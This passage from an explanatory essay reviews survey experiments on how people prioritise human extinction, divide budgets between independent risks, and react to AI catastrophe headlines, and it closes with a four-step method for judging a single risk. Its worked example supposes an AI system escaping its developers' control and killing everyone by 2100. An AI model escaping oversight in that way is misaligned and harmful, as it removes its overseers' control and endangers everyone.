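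In another experiment with 568 Americans, Coleman and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching some participants to calculate expected value by multiplying how likely an outcome is by how good or bad it would be. One exercise involved a volcanic eruption that was unlikely but still worth preparing for because it could kill thousands. Of those trained, 85% got at least two of three practice questions right. The researchers then told them to apply the method to extinction.

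The training didn't raise the priority of extinction, which averaged −0.69 with training and −0.68 without. The required likelihood also barely differed, with medians of 20% with training and 22% without. But people with training thought extinction less likely, estimating 5% compared with 12% among those without. A larger share of them therefore thought extinction too unlikely to come first, at 77% compared with 61%. Perhaps the exercises made people more comfortable with low numbers, as the odds format seems to have done, but the experiment did not test this.

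Coleman and colleagues offer three explanations for why the training failed. People may not have known how to apply the method to extinction, they may already have been reasoning in roughly that way, or their priorities may be fairly fixed, whatever they say about probabilities. The city experiment fits the third explanation best, because people in it changed their threshold but kept their priorities.

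Priorities may not be so fixed, though. Among participants given no special prompt or training, the average was +0.54 in the city experiment in January 2023 and −0.68 in the training experiment two months later. That gap is far larger than the effect of either intervention. The samples may have differed, but everyone in the January experiment had also just read about a risk that would kill the entire world's population if it happened. Such details might affect priorities more than training in multiplication does.

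The researchers also mention motives that their studies did not properly test. People might think that those who are suffering now should be helped first, or that society has duties that don't depend on results. Some may consider extinction inevitable and think that postponing it achieves little. Others may not really believe the numbers they write down, since the answer format changes them so easily. All five studies asked about extinction in general, so a survey that described one particular danger from AI could get different answers.

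### Dividing money between several risks

Even people who want to prevent extinction may spend the money badly. If the dangers it faces are independent, humanity's chance of surviving them all is the product of its chances against each. Suppose it has a 4% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another. Its chance of surviving both is

0.04 × 0.40 = 1.6%.

With the same money, it could raise the 4% to 9% or the 40% to 80%. Doubling 40% looks much better, because it adds 40 points instead of five. But the results are

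0.09 × 0.40 = 3.6% and 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%.

The five points are worth more because they multiply the overall chance of survival by 2.25, while the 40 points only double it. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) uses this example and works out the best way to divide a budget. For each risk, its formula divides the present chance of survival (s) by the number of points the whole budget would add (a), and gives more money to the risk with the lower s/a. Here the ratios are 4/5 = 0.8 and 40/40 = 1, so the first risk gets 60% of the money and the second gets 40%. The chance of surviving both is then 0.07 × 0.56, or about 3.9%.

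Elga and colleagues asked 783 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three risks, across problems with different odds. People correctly gave more to risks that money could easily reduce, but still slightly too little. They paid too little attention to how low the chance of survival already was, so they gave too little to the deadliest risks. They also spread the money too evenly.

Splitting the budget equally can be harmless or very harmful. In the example above, it gives a 3.9% chance of survival, almost exactly the same as the best split. But suppose the chances of surviving two risks are 50% and 90%, and the whole budget could add 40 percentage points to the first or five to the second. Spending everything on the first raises the overall chance from 45% to 81%, while an equal split raises it only to about 65%.

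Most people's estimates imply that humanity has a better than 90% chance of surviving each danger. If so, raising that chance by one percentage point improves the overall chance of survival by nearly the same amount whichever danger is chosen, so the main task is to find out where money would reduce the risk most. The counterintuitive lesson about the deadliest risks matters most to people who think humanity's chances are already poor.

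Elga and colleagues tried two remedies with nearly 1,300 more people. One group saw the effect of spending as a higher chance of survival instead of a lower chance of disaster. Another group also saw how many times larger the chance of surviving each risk would become if that risk got the whole budget, so they didn't have to work it out. Neither change improved the choices. The extra number seems to have confused people, since 59% of the group that saw it failed a check on attention and understanding, compared with about a third of the others.

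They suggest showing people complete budgets, each with the overall risk that would remain, so that nobody has to multiply. That seems sensible, but they haven't tested it. They also note that real programmes usually achieve less with each extra dollar, and that their participants were members of the public dealing with abstract risks. Ministers with expert staff might do better.

### Whether extinction warnings crowd out other concerns

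Richards and colleagues argued that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about its present harms and others about its benefits. According to the University of Zurich, the headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms.

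*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the experiments as evidence that the "distraction" argument is false. They are good evidence against the argument as it applies to ordinary readers' feelings. But they show only that one worry did not weaken the other, which is less than the claim in the post's title that one worry usually strengthens the other.

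Studies of how people feel after reading a few headlines don't settle whether attention to superintelligence displaces attention to other AI harms in a parliament. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a committee that spends its only free week on superintelligence can't spend it on discrimination by hiring software. To test whether this happens, researchers would have to follow budgets, hearings and laws.

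### Judging one risk in four steps

People often let one judgement determine another. They assign a high probability to a risk because they are angry at a company, or excuse the company because they think the probability is low. They can guard against this by answering four questions separately about a specific risk, such as the risk that an AI system escapes its developers' control and kills everyone by 2100.

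Someone estimating the risk from AI should describe the event and the date, then write the estimate both as a percentage and as a 1-in-N chance. If 2% seems right but 1 in 50 seems absurdly high, they don't yet have a settled estimate and should use a range. Experiments have shown that the format changes people's answers, but they haven't shown that using both formats makes estimates of extinction more accurate.

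**Severity.** She should assume the event happens and judge how bad it would be. Eight billion people would die, and she has to decide whether the lost future also counts. Comparing humanity with a city of a million is one way to grasp the scale, but it did not change people's priorities when Coleman and colleagues tested it.

**Tractability.** She should then ask how much a programme would reduce the risk, and at what cost. Suppose spending $10 billion on testing and containing AI systems would cut the risk by a quarter. If the risk is 2%, the programme would save an expected 40 million lives at $250 each. If it is 1 in 30 million, the programme would save about 67 lives at $150 million each. American regulators value preventing a death at about $9 million, so by their standard the programme is worth funding only at the higher risk, unless future generations count. Both probabilities are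 median answers from the same sample of college graduates, which shows how much can depend on the first step. Elga and colleagues found that when a researcher tells people how much spending would reduce a risk, they take it into account, but nobody knows the true figure for AI.

**Moral objection.** Finally, she should ask whether anyone has the right to impose the risk, who would profit from it and who agreed to it. She may object to a company's gamble even if she thinks the danger is tiny, and can demand a public vote or stricter rules on that ground without inflating her estimate. Saeri and colleagues had experts rate probability and severity separately from who was most vulnerable and most responsible. The experts named users and the general public as most vulnerable, and developers and governments as most responsible. They could evidently answer these questions separately, but no study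 cited here has tested whether doing so helps people judge the danger from AI better.
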